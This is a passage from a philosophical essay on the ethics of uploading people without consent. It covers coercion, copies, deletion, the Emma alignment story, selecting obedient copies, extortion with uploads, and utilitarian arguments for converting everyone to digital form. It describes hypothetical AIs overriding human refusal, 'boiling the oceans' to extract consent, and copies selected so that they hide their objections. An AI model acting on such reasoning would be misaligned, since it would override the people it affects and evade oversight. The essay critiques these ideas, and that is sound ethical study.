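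Neither reply helps someone who wants to upload her by force. If she cannot know whether she would like being an upload, the uploader probably cannot know either. Transformative experience also complicates consent on reflection. She lacks the knowledge that matters if she reflects before the scan, and if she reflects after it, her preferences have changed, so her answer is another form of later approval. Greenblatt's rule works best when both versions of her would agree.

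### Manufacturing a yes

An uploader that wanted consent could also arrange to get it, most crudely by making threats. Philosophers usually define coercion as threatening to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or ought to be, unless they agree. It's harder to say what is wrong when nobody makes a threat but every alternative is terrible.

A lack of good alternatives cannot invalidate consent by itself. If it did, nobody could validly accept an unpleasant drug that was the only thing keeping them alive. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors amputated limbs to save people who had no better option, and their patients' consent counted. On one view, consent fails when the offer itself unfairly removes the person's other options, as a mugger's offer does. A hospital that offers to upload a dying patient has not taken away any of the patient's options, but an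 AI that boils the oceans and then offers uploads has taken away every alternative, so consent given to the AI would count for much less, even if the person signed the same form.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch develops the related idea that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice helped cause it in a certain way. This would explain why an offer can be suspect even when people sincerely want it. Someone who longs to be an upload because a company has spent years making biological life miserable has not chosen freely, even though nobody threatened them. To show that the consent was real, an uploader could provide decent shelter to everyone, including those who refused, and see how many still signed up.

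Digital minds make subtler methods possible. Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies could find a mind's psychological weaknesses. An uploader who secretly copied a woman could try out sales pitches on the copy, resetting it after each failure. If each new pitch had a one in five chance of working, 20 attempts would find a successful one about 99 per cent of the time. The uploader could then use that pitch on the woman herself, who would hear one persuasive pitch and know nothing about the failures.

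It could also edit an upload first and ask for its agreement afterwards. Bradley and Saad observe that the upload's consent then comes too late to cover the process that produced it. Its consent doesn't cover later edits either if it depends on the compliance that the first edit created.

### Signing for a copy

In the cases so far, the person who consents is at least arguably the person who lives with the result. But if the scan leaves the original unharmed, the original consents, is scanned and goes home, while the upload wakes up in the computer and lives with the result.

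The IEET essay argues that the original and the upload are the same person, so the original's consent is enough. It compares copying to plastic surgery. Just as someone may choose to have 22 operations on their face, they may choose to go from one instance to two. On this view, any pain the upload feels is the original's own pain.

The comparison with surgery stops holding soon after the scan. A surgical patient lives with any injuries from the operation, but if technicians hurt the upload, the original feels nothing and may never hear about it. On Parfit's view, the original has reason to care about the upload as she would about her own future, which makes her a better proxy than a stranger but doesn't give her complete authority. Even people who are certain to live with the results cannot give up every right by agreement. Simmons (1998) notes in *Consent* that most legal systems will not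 enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill you. Volunteers in a medical trial can leave whenever they like, and many ethicists think they should not be able to give up that right in advance.

The original's consent can therefore cover taking her memories and starting the upload, but it can't commit the upload to years of work. The upload may remember signing the form and feel bound by it, and may well be happy to start work, since it shares all her motives. But once it is awake, somebody can ask whether it agrees to the work, and it needs an option besides working or being deleted.

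Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent cannot reliably protect digital minds, because employers could choose to copy the rare people who would agree to be exploited. If one person in 10,000 would happily work without pay or rest, an employer could copy that person a million times and have a million willing workers without editing or threatening anybody. They also oppose creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

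### A copy that would not otherwise exist

Suppose a company secretly copies an engineer, and the copy complains. The company can reply that the copy would never have existed if the company had respected the engineer's rights. So long as the copy's life is worth living, the company can say that it has made nobody worse off.

This is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. He imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. If she waited, she could give a child a better start in life, but it would be a different child. The child she has now cannot say it would have been better off if she had waited. Most people still feel she had a reason to wait, but it is hard to say what the reason was.

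The non-identity defence does not apply to the original, whose memories the company took. It also works only if the upload is a new person. If the original survives as the upload, the company has done all this to someone who already existed. After a destructive scan, the company therefore loses the defence if it says the upload is the original, and admits to having killed the original if it says the upload is somebody new.

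Copies who really are new people may still have rights-based complaints. Bradley and Saad cite several philosophers who have argued that an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off overall. One of them, James Woodward, described an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Similarly, a copy whose makers confine it and force it to work has a complaint about that treatment, even if it is glad to be alive.

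The company might answer that it would never have made the copy except to do the work, so the copy's only alternative was not to exist. That was true before the scan, but once the copy is awake, the company can free it or confine it, and the copy is worse off confined. The non-identity problem covers only burdens that nobody could remove without preventing the copy's existence, such as having come from a stolen scan.

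Uploading someone without consent probably doesn't wrong the copy in every case. If the company frees the copy at once, gives it money and apologises, the copy may have no complaint. It never agreed to exist, but neither did anyone else. The original person would still have a strong complaint.

### A dying population

The strongest case for uploading people without consent is an emergency that the rescuer did not cause. A natural disaster might leave a million people unconscious and certain to die within hours, with scanners ready and no other treatment that would work. Insisting on consent would then mean letting all of them die, including those who would have asked to be scanned.

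The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Bradley and Saad also cite, thinks it can be right to injure an unconscious person to save them from something worse, but not to give them a pure benefit. A rescuer may break someone's arm while pulling them from a wreck, but a surgeon may not break it to give them a superb memory. This distinction supports scanning the dying, which resembles the rescue, but not scanning healthy people to improve their lives, which resembles the surgery.

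The rescuer will upload some people who would have refused and fail to upload some who would have accepted. Suppose 40 per cent of the million would accept uploading on reflection. Scanning everyone and running the uploads would then rescue 400,000 people who would have wanted it and awaken 600,000 who would rather have died. If every wanted rescue counts the same, and so does every unwanted awakening, this is worthwhile only if an unwanted awakening is less than two-thirds as bad as a wanted rescue is good. That seems plausible if an upload can ask within minutes to be stopped and the rescuer will comply. If only 10 per cent would accept, an unwanted awakening would have to be less than one-ninth as bad as a wanted rescue is good.

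The rescuer can avoid much of this gamble by preserving people without running them. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and perhaps reviving people, treats emulation as one possible way to revive a preserved brain. The rescuer would then have time to look for written instructions, talk to friends and test whether the scans work. Some people would still object to being preserved at all, and if preservation fails, those who wanted rescue will have lost their chance.

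An emergency of this kind would permit scanning or preserving people who cannot answer and are not known to object, but not scanning people who had refused, even if they then died. Anyone still conscious should get to choose, and a rescuer with a week's warning could ask most of the population. Running a scan would not give the rescuer permission to edit the upload, copy it or put it to work. As soon as the upload could understand its situation, it should get to decide whether to continue.

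The rescuer would also take on a long-term obligation. Sandberg warned that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to care for. If one scan in ten caused such damage, a rescue of a million people would leave 100,000 damaged uploads, some perhaps unable to say whether they wanted to continue living.

A rescuer who caused the disaster has a much weaker justification for uploading people without their consent. Bradley and Saad argue similarly that Emma's creators cannot excuse destroying her as self-defence, because they knowingly created the danger. An AI that had made the Earth uninhabitable might still do better to scan the dying than to abandon them, just as an arsonist should help people out of the building, but it would remain responsible for leaving them no other way to live.

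## What could be done to people who exist only as software?

The disaster victims at the end of the last section would depend on their rescuer to restart them, leave their minds alone and stop running them if they asked. Any upload would depend in the same way on whoever controlled its computer. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* points out that this should worry people more if they believe they would survive as the upload. Someone who expects the scan to kill them doesn't expect to experience what happens to the upload.

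In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if they need something in order to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and the other person is free to withhold it. Small children are vulnerable in this way until they grow up, but an upload with an adult's mind could remain so for its whole existence.

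### What a controller can do

| Power over the upload | Nearest wrong to a human | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copying it | Kidnapping | Nobody goes missing, so nobody raises the alarm |
| Pausing it | Drugging someone unconscious | The upload doesn't age, and can't tell whether a second or a century has passed |
| Deleting it | Killing | Another copy may still be running |
| Restoring an earlier state | Secretly giving someone a drug that wipes their memory | Everything since the save goes, including decisions and changes of heart |
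| Changing its speed | Cutting someone off from other people | A fast upload may wait months for a reply, while a slow one may miss its friends' lives |
| Editing its memory or motives | Brainwashing | The edit may take seconds, and the upload may sincerely defend it |
| Reading its thoughts | Secret surveillance | A human prisoner can at least keep quiet |
| Controlling everything it perceives | Imprisonment with false news from outside | A human prisoner knows there are walls |

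Several of these powers are worse in combination. A controller could abuse an upload and then restore the previous day's version, which would have no memory of the abuse and so, unlike a human victim, could not describe it. An interrogator could ask a prisoner the same question five hundred times, resetting the prisoner after each attempt so that they remembered none of the earlier ones.

These powers would probably not all arrive together. Anyone who can run an upload can also copy, pause, delete and restore it, because these are ordinary operations on files. Finding a particular thought or removing a particular loyalty requires knowing how brains store thoughts and loyalties, and engineers might get an emulation running without knowing that. Trial and error could partly substitute for this knowledge, as it did for the uploader in the last section who tested sales pitches on a copy.

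Chomanski asks whether it could ever be right to create someone so exposed. He imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child if a man named Balthasar accepts one condition. The child will have an indestructible implant that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if people there are selfish and cruel. He concludes that the ethics of making emulations depends mainly on what other people will do with their power, and therefore on institutions.

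Forced uploading is harder to defend than the genie's offer because the embryo had almost no other chance of a life, whereas a healthy adult already had one in which nobody held the button. The person now holding it has also just ignored the adult's refusal, which gives little reason to expect them to act justly.

### Crimes inside a computer

Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison, copy, manipulate or murder digital minds entirely inside a computer, where nobody would see it. A data centre full of prisoners would look like any other data centre, whereas a private jail for humans needs a building and food, and a neighbour may hear something.

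They also argue that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. The thief takes a person who can suffer, be put to work or be sold, even though the version left behind carries on as before and may never find out. Piracy is worse than kidnapping in one respect, because the thieves may still have a thousand other copies after police recover one. How often this happens would depend on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour developing brain emulation in the open, but they accept that openness may be more dangerous if computers turn out to be deeply and unavoidably insecure.

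A digital person could also be trapped inside another mind. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the harm an AI does to conscious beings it creates within its own thinking. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a digital actor who plays a character in pain. This is harmless if the actor only pretends, but a method actor might model the character in such detail that the model really suffers, even though the actor feels fine.

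An AI could commit mind crime while trying to be considerate. To find out who would consent to uploading on reflection, it might simulate each person thinking the question over. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious and it ran a hundred for each of eight billion people, it would create and delete 800 billion minds before it had scanned anybody. Nobody knows whether predicting a person takes that much detail. People predict their friends fairly well without creating another conscious mind, and Bostrom and Shulman think any significant degree of consciousness requires a lot of computation. The danger is greatest when an AI tries to make its predictions almost perfectly accurate.

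### Deleting a copy after an hour

Suppose Dana, whose scan a technician ran on two computers, is now two uploads. After an hour, the technician deletes one of them.

In one way, the deletion destroys very little. If Dana was 40, the deleted copy had about 350,000 hours of memories, and the other copy has all but one of them. A patient whose sedative erases her memory of an hour of surgery loses about as much, and nobody thinks she has died. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad partly because it irreversibly ends experience and identity, but that emulations can have "partial deaths" that seem less bad. An emulation might risk its life, be destroyed, and be restored from a backup without its most recent memories. Parfit would presumably agree, because almost everything he thought mattered continues in the other copy.

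The patient differs from the deleted copy in one respect, though. The same brain goes through the surgery and wakes up afterward, whereas Dana's surviving copy spent the whole hour somewhere else. If each running copy is a separate person, the technician killed someone who had lived for only an hour and who lost the chance to live as long as the survivor.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests a rule that avoids questions about consciousness. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. Under this rule, deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, because society loses something it cannot replace. Deleting one of several copies is at worst like damaging property, since someone can restore it from a backup.

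This rule would protect a unique upload even from people who were sure it felt nothing. But it gives the wrong answer if copies are conscious. A controller with one backup could repeatedly start and delete terrified copies, and under this rule that would be no worse than vandalism. The backup also doesn't save anyone unless someone runs it.

Copies also diverge once they live separately. Aaronson thinks destroying something is worse the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace, so even on his account, deleting a copy that has lived separately for ten years destroys ten years of life that no backup contains. That copy may have its own marriage and a half-written novel, and on almost any view deleting it is killing. If the copy has lived separately for only an hour, knew it would be deleted and didn't mind, deletion seems much closer to losing an hour's memory. No particular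 day separates the two cases. If a copy begs to continue after an hour, a controller who is unsure can pause it instead of deleting it, which takes only some storage.

### Emma

The story of Emma, the emulation whose confinement the last section described, gives the fullest account of what a developer might do with these powers. Bradley and Saad use her story to argue that making a conscious AI safe could easily involve treating it terribly.

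The story is set in 2080. After AI disasters in the 2030s, governments have banned any AI more advanced than a language model called GPT-7, so a non-profit named OpenMind turns to brain emulation. Its first result, Emma, is an average of the volunteers' scans and is initially barely coherent. She reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis after the equivalent of several million years of processing, and can think clearly after about another million.

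OpenMind then tests whether she is safe by secretly putting her in virtual situations where her interests conflict with humanity's, often letting her believe she has escaped into the real world. When she makes a choice OpenMind dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It makes her feel fear or stress whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It puts her through bereavement and betrayal to check that her new values hold, and makes her averse to reflecting on them. For office work, it keeps returning her to a moment when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. OpenMind puts her on sale after about ten billion subjective years of testing, spread over many copies. It also sells special editions to armies and totalitarian regimes.

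Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs her:

- It creates her as a tool, foreseeing the harm, and destroys many earlier versions of her.
- It makes her suffer, deceives her and brainwashes her.
- It watches her thoughts, confines her and stunts her abilities.
- It works her without fair pay and gives her no say in the rules she lives under.

An eleventh challenge is to show that nothing else is wrong. Emma's mind has developed so strangely that she may be vulnerable to "alien harms", forms of suffering that no human can experience or imagine.

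Fixes tend to create new problems. OpenMind could save backups instead of deleting old versions, but it would then have more minds to look after and would need a way to avoid ever destroying them. It could try to block states that correspond to pain in humans, but much of Emma's training puts her in states no human brain has ever been in. It could also argue that a less scrupulous company would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, the companies create the race they fear.

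Doubt about whether Emma is conscious doesn't excuse OpenMind either. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. Over ten billion subjective years, even a 1 per cent chance gives an expected 100 million years lived by somebody who matters. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should resolve the ethical problems first. They don't claim that it can't be done ethically.

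They wrote the story to include every wrong on the list, and they say it is not a forecast. Many of the wrongs arise because OpenMind fears what Emma might do. An uploader who only wanted to keep people alive could avoid most of these wrongs. One who wanted workers would have all of OpenMind's reasons for control and would face more resistance, because a kidnapped engineer would remember her family and want to go home, whereas Emma is a composite with no earlier life.

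### Damaged uploads and willing volunteers

In her psychotic stage, Emma resembles the brain-damaged emulations that Sandberg warned about. BioEdge quotes his view that if we may not pull the plug on a human in a given condition, we may not pull it on an emulation in the same condition. Researchers could end up with a large number of emulation "patients" that need significant resources and contribute nothing to improving the technology. He leaves open whether researchers may store these patients while trying to make a better version.

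The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks researchers should not start building conscious machines. According to Gizmodo, he compared the first such machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have mental disabilities for research. No ethics committee would approve that experiment, but the machines would also feel their deficits and would have no representative on the committee. Carboncopies, the foundation that criticised Eon's fly, lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems. A laboratory that tried a hundred settings before one worked might have created 99 impaired minds. It could stop after the first bad results, unlike an uploader hurrying to scan a population before it died.

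Sandberg also asks whether an emulation could volunteer for a very painful or lethal experiment, knowing that researchers would delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. Current research ethics would forbid this, though he notes that views about acceptable suffering have changed. Hanley, Bains and Church (2018), in *Review of Scientific Self-Experimentation*, argue that human self-experimentation faces no ethical barrier, because there is nobody else to protect when the investigator is also the subject.

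When an upload volunteers for a painful experiment, someone else may bear the pain. If she sends a copy and stays behind, the copy suffers while she gets the credit. If she goes in herself and is replaced by a backup afterwards, the one who agreed bears the pain, but the backup remembers none of it and may volunteer again. In both cases the one who suffers remembers agreeing, so the important safeguard is whether she can still stop the experiment once it hurts. Without that, a person restored from a backup every day could go through the same agony repeatedly and report no complaints, because she wouldn't remember it.

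### Selecting for obedience

An employer could also get compliant workers without hurting or editing anybody. The last section described copying the rare person who would agree to be exploited. If no such person is available, the employer could copy someone who objects and select the more compliant copies.

Suppose an uploaded engineer refuses 80 of every 100 tasks. The employer makes 1,000 copies and gives each a different week, with different colleagues, news and conversations. The copies drift apart, so that their refusals vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 5. In a normal distribution, the lowest of 1,000 values is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the average, which here is 16 tasks. The employer keeps the copy that refuses only 64, discards the other 999, and repeats the process:

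| Round | Tasks refused by the best copy | Copies discarded so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 64 | 999 |
| 2 | 48 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 32 | 2,997 |
| 4 | 16 | 3,996 |
| 5 | about 0 | 4,995 |

If the copies run at a hundred times normal speed, the whole process takes less than nine hours. The discarded copies will have lived through a combined total of almost a century. The employer can then make a million copies of the winner, who remembers every step of her change of heart and sees it as her own.

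Selection works faster here than in animal breeding because a copy inherits everything its parent has learned. But if half the variation is luck, such as a good mood on the day of the test, each round achieves half as much, and the employer in the example needs ten rounds. Some commitments may not change at all in a few weeks. Selection also favors copies that hide their objections, so the employer may end up with a skilled liar unless it can also read her thoughts.

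Competition would push employers to select workers who don't demand weekends off, because a firm whose workers did would struggle against its rivals. The economist Robin Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that emulations could copy themselves so quickly that wages would fall to near subsistence, and that they would have to work most of the time. But this market for emulated workers may never exist if AI does the work instead.

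### Suffering at high speed

Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If an upload runs a thousand times faster than a brain and its operator leaves it in pain for eight hours overnight, it will suffer for eleven months. Emma's story assumes much greater speeds. OpenMind puts her through ten million years in just under two years, so each minute lasts more than nine years for her. The Fudan simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain, so a single emulation would need computers hundreds of millions of times faster to match Emma's speed. Many slower copies could together experience the same total subjective time.

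The human body limits torture because the victim eventually faints or dies. An upload might not do either, and whoever controls it could restore it and start again.

Most motives for forced uploading give nobody a reason to deliberately torture the people uploaded, and doing so would usually waste computing power. An AI that wants to trade brain scans can leave them switched off. An employer wants people who work well, and even OpenMind finds that Emma does her paperwork best when she feels rested.

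Suffering by accident or neglect is much more plausible. OpenMind uses fear because it works as a training tool, and Bradley and Saad point out that its incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. Chomanski cites several philosophers who worry that researchers will cause enormous suffering through engineering errors and never realise it, because they cannot tell which systems are conscious.

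Sadists are rare, but each one could abuse many copies of a person. If ten million people could run stolen uploads at home and one in 100,000 of them was a sadist, there would be 100 sadists. If each ran 10,000 copies, they would have a million victims. Any particular upload would probably avoid this, but if there were many uploads and no way to inspect private computers, some would probably be abused.

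### Uploads as hostages

Someone who held uploads could also use them for extortion, threatening to hurt them unless a relative, a government or a rival AI gave in. Bostrom and Shulman discuss extortion only in general terms. They suggest that threats are sometimes each side's best move in a negotiation, and that brinkmanship can then end in major losses for everyone.

A simple model shows why uploads would make convenient hostages. Let $p$ be the chance that the target gives in, $G$ what the extortionist then gains, and $c$ what the extortionist loses by carrying out the threat after a refusal. The threat is worth making if

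$$p \times G > (1 - p) \times c$$

If $G$ is 100 and $c$ is 10, the target has to be more than 9 per cent likely to give in. Holding and hurting human hostages is difficult and dangerous, so $c$ is high. Hurting uploads on a hidden computer might bring $c$ down to 0.1, and then a one in a thousand chance of the target giving in would be enough.

The model assumes that the extortionist keeps its word. Once the target has refused, hurting the hostages gains nothing, so a sensible extortionist might give up. But it might still hurt them to make its next threat more believable, or it might have set up a program in advance to carry out the threat automatically. Targets could make commitments too. Threatening a government would be pointless if it could prove that it would never pay, and Bostrom and Shulman hope that AI will discourage hardball tactics by making commitments credible. An extortionist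 could also send a convincing fake of an upload in pain, which would spare the real upload unless the target had learned to ignore fakes and asked for proof.

Extortion using uploads seems most likely to come from ordinary criminals. A gang with a stolen copy of someone's daughter doesn't need to be sophisticated, and few parents could commit in advance to refusing its demands. Threats between superintelligent AIs, with billions of uploads as hostages, are more speculative. They require one AI that cares what happens to uploads and another that expects to gain more from extortion than from trade, and two AIs that could predict each other well might settle before anyone was hurt. Threatening uploads is only worthwhile if the target cares about them, so a humane government would be more exposed than a callous one until it had convinced everyone that it would not give in.

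## How many digital minds could there be, and do numbers justify force?

Anyone who can run one upload can run a thousand given enough computing power, so the eventual number of digital minds depends mostly on how much computing power exists and how much each mind needs. The number matters because enough happy digital lives might seem to outweigh eight billion people's objections to being uploaded.

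### How much computing does a mind need?

Engineers measure computation in operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 10²⁶ operations will run it for 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. If it needs 10¹⁸ a second, the same number of operations will run it for about three years. For comparison, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)* cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a large AI model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

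The lower figure comes from Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

His main method starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. He allows between 1 and 100 operations for each signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

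Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation has much higher estimates. They are 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations a second for the three levels of detail that experts at a workshop found most plausible (AI Impacts, 2015). At the lowest level, the computer updates 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal is arriving. The middle level adds the electrical state of thousands of small compartments in each neuron, and the highest also tracks the chemicals inside them.

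The figures also differ because Carlsmith asks what it takes to match a brain's abilities, which an AI could do without working like a brain. An upload has to reproduce one particular brain, so his range may be too low for uploads. It could also be too high, because much of what neurons do may be noise or repetition. Carlsmith is more convinced by the arguments that less computing would be enough than by the arguments that more is needed.

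The table shows how much depends on this. Its last column assumes computers that together perform 10²⁷ operations a second.

| Operations a second for one mind | Experience from 10²⁶ operations | Minds running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 320,000 years | 100 trillion |
| 10¹⁵ | 3,200 years | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁷ | 32 years | 10 billion |
| 10¹⁸ | 3 years | 1 billion |
| 10²² | 3 hours | 100,000 |
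| 10²⁵ | 10 seconds | 100 |

In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith cites an estimate that Nvidia's installed chips were equivalent to about 4 million H100s, an AI chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The estimate dates from 2025 and is well out of date. Uploading everyone alive would have taken about 2,000 times as many chips if each person needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 2 million times as many if each needed 10¹⁸.

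### The long run

If chip production keeps growing, energy eventually becomes the limit. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a human brain runs on about 20. If digital minds used as little power as brains do, and collectors captured all the Sun's light, 2 × 10²⁵ minds could run at once. That is about 2.5 quadrillion for every person now alive. Over a billion years, with each life lasting a century, there would be 2 × 10³² lives around one star, and the galaxy has at least 100 billion stars.

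Any of these assumptions could fail. Computers might always need far more power than brains, people might never build the collectors, and whoever controls them might prefer to use the energy for something else. But even if each digital mind needed a million times as much power as a brain, the Sun could still support more than two billion of them for every person alive today. The count would be zero, however, if no program is conscious.

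### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen researched digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academic specialists, and seven were professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have subjective experience, and counted only those whose capacity to be well or badly off was at least roughly equal to a human's.

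The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone will create one. The median estimates were a 20 per cent chance of this by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital mind to be an AI produced by machine learning.

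Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be such an AI, created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were two years for a million humans, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. A few respondents expected much slower growth, which raised the mean for a trillion to nearly 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never". One argument for rapid growth was that a trillion minds at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would need only 10²⁷ operations a second in total. That much computing power, after allowing for better algorithms, may well exist by the time anyone creates the first digital mind.

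Respondents leaned slightly towards expecting these minds to be well off overall, with an average of 4.4 on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 strongly positive. A fifth expected the balance to be negative. Optimists pointed out that developers could design minds to be happy and that happy workers might be more productive. Pessimists expected painful training, dull work and owners who did not believe that their software could feel anything.

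Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part in their survey. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50 per cent among both AI experts and digital minds researchers, but 15 per cent among the seven forecasters.

### Do identical copies count twice?

All these totals assume that every running program adds a mind. Suppose a technician runs the same upload on two computers with identical inputs, so both copies have the same thoughts at the same moments. According to Bostrom and Shulman, the two runs contain "twice as much" conscious experience as one.

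Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that identical experiences in different brains count separately, by showing what follows if they count only once. Copying a brain in agony would then do no harm, because it would add no pain. If the universe is infinite, as it may well be, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could add pain or pleasure to the world. A person's experience could also stop because their brain had entered a state that a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in.

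Bostrom could find only one philosopher, Zuboff, who had explicitly taken the other side. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines that surgeons exchange the parts of a person's body, bit by bit, with those of an exact duplicate. No single step seems to make the person change places with the duplicate, yet by the end the two seem to have swapped. Zuboff concludes that one person was in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, regardless of which brain we say ended up where.

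Even if two runs contain twice the experience, they might not be twice as valuable. Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes 100 identical simulations of our world whose operators are running out of money. They can shut down 99, or take a bet with a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing every one. Both options save one simulation on average, but Dai would much rather keep one for certain, and expects most people to agree. That suggests extra copies add little once one is safe. A commenter answered that we should distrust this intuition because it evolved in creatures that could not be copied. Another thought that someone who had to delete eight minds from a group of nine identical Bobs and one Alice should obviously delete eight Bobs.

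Dai's case is better evidence that people value variety and survival than that the extra copies feel nothing. It is much harder to believe that torturing a second identical copy would add little harm. The dispute matters little for ordinary uploads, whose experiences would diverge as soon as they led separate lives. It matters most if an AI picked one upload's happiest afternoon and ran it 10²⁵ times. That would be the greatest good anyone had ever done if Bostrom and Shulman are right that value simply adds up, but it might be worth little more than one pleasant afternoon if Dai's intuition is right.

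Counting copies also requires a rule for when one mind has become two. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer in half lengthwise by sliding an insulating sheet through every wire and component. He thinks the second mind appears when each half could carry on by itself if its inputs changed. On this view, a machine that does every small step twice for reliability but merges the results each time runs only one mind. He also argues that imperfect insulation can produce a fractional quantity of experience.

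### Minds that get more from less

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, which get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. Some depend on a particular theory of what makes a life go well, and several would not apply to an ordinary human upload.

| Route | How it would work | Would an unedited upload have it? |
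|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | An adult mind can be copied almost at once | Yes |
| Cost of living | No food, housing or medicine, and cheap virtual goods | Yes, if emulation becomes cheap |
| Speed | A thousand years of experience in one calendar year | Yes, on fast enough hardware |
| More time spent happy | No boredom, and no need to be hungry to enjoy a meal | Only partly, because human boredom comes with the brain |
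| More intense pleasure | Joys beyond anything a human brain can produce | No |
| Easy wishes | A mind that mainly wants at least 14 stars to exist | No |
| Stronger wishes | Desires more powerful than any human's | No |
| Other goods | Superhuman knowledge, friendship, achievement or virtue | Partly |
| Size of mind | Whatever size yields the most welfare for its cost | No |

The argument that digital minds could feel more intense pleasure than humans do starts from evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating affects those chances nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored terrible pain more strongly than equally intense pleasure. An engineer could make digital minds with pleasures as intense as the worst human pains.

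*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, written for the research group Arb Research, argues that rapid reproduction does not belong on Shulman and Bostrom's list, because digital minds could produce most of the world's welfare through numbers alone, without any of them being especially efficient. It also objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that running a digital mind would be cheaper than keeping a human alive. It adds that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, which would not be an ideal life on theories that value a balance of different goods.

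Running digital minds faster may not increase their welfare either. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, asks whether welfare depends on how long an experience feels or how long it lasts by the clock. If it depends on clock time, running a happy upload a thousand times faster adds nothing to its welfare. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would account for only 7.5 per cent of all digital welfare.

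Still, digital minds could be more efficient than humans without being that extraordinary. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 times as much life for the same energy, even if each digital life were no better than a human one.

### The argument for converting everyone

Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. For them, efficient digital minds make possible an argument for converting the whole biological population:

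1. Digital minds can be conscious, and their welfare counts as much as anyone else's.
2. The resources that now support biological people would produce more welfare if they supported digital minds.
3. More total welfare is always better.
4. It is right to do whatever has the best outcome, by force if necessary.
5. So it is right to convert the biological population to digital form, whether or not people agree.

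The conclusion has no natural stopping point. Let a unit of resources produce $h$ units of welfare when it supports humans and $d$ when it supports digital minds. Moving an amount $x$ from humans to digital minds changes the total by

$$x \times (d - h)$$

If $d$ is larger than $h$, every transfer is an improvement, and the best outcome has no biological people. Shulman and Bostrom accept that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian should give them everything and "let humanity perish" once people were no longer useful, though they do not recommend this.

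The argument gives only weak support to *uploading* anyone. A human upload keeps its human boredom, its limited pleasures and a large visual system that may contribute little to its welfare. A total utilitarian system that could design minds would do better to replace people with minds that produce welfare more efficiently. If it scanned people first, the same argument would soon favor replacing their uploads, because the computers running them could run happier minds.

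The second premise also requires digital lives to be good. If the fifth of survey respondents who expect a negative balance are right, creating more of these minds makes the world worse. A negative balance seems especially likely for people uploaded against their will.

### Does anyone benefit?

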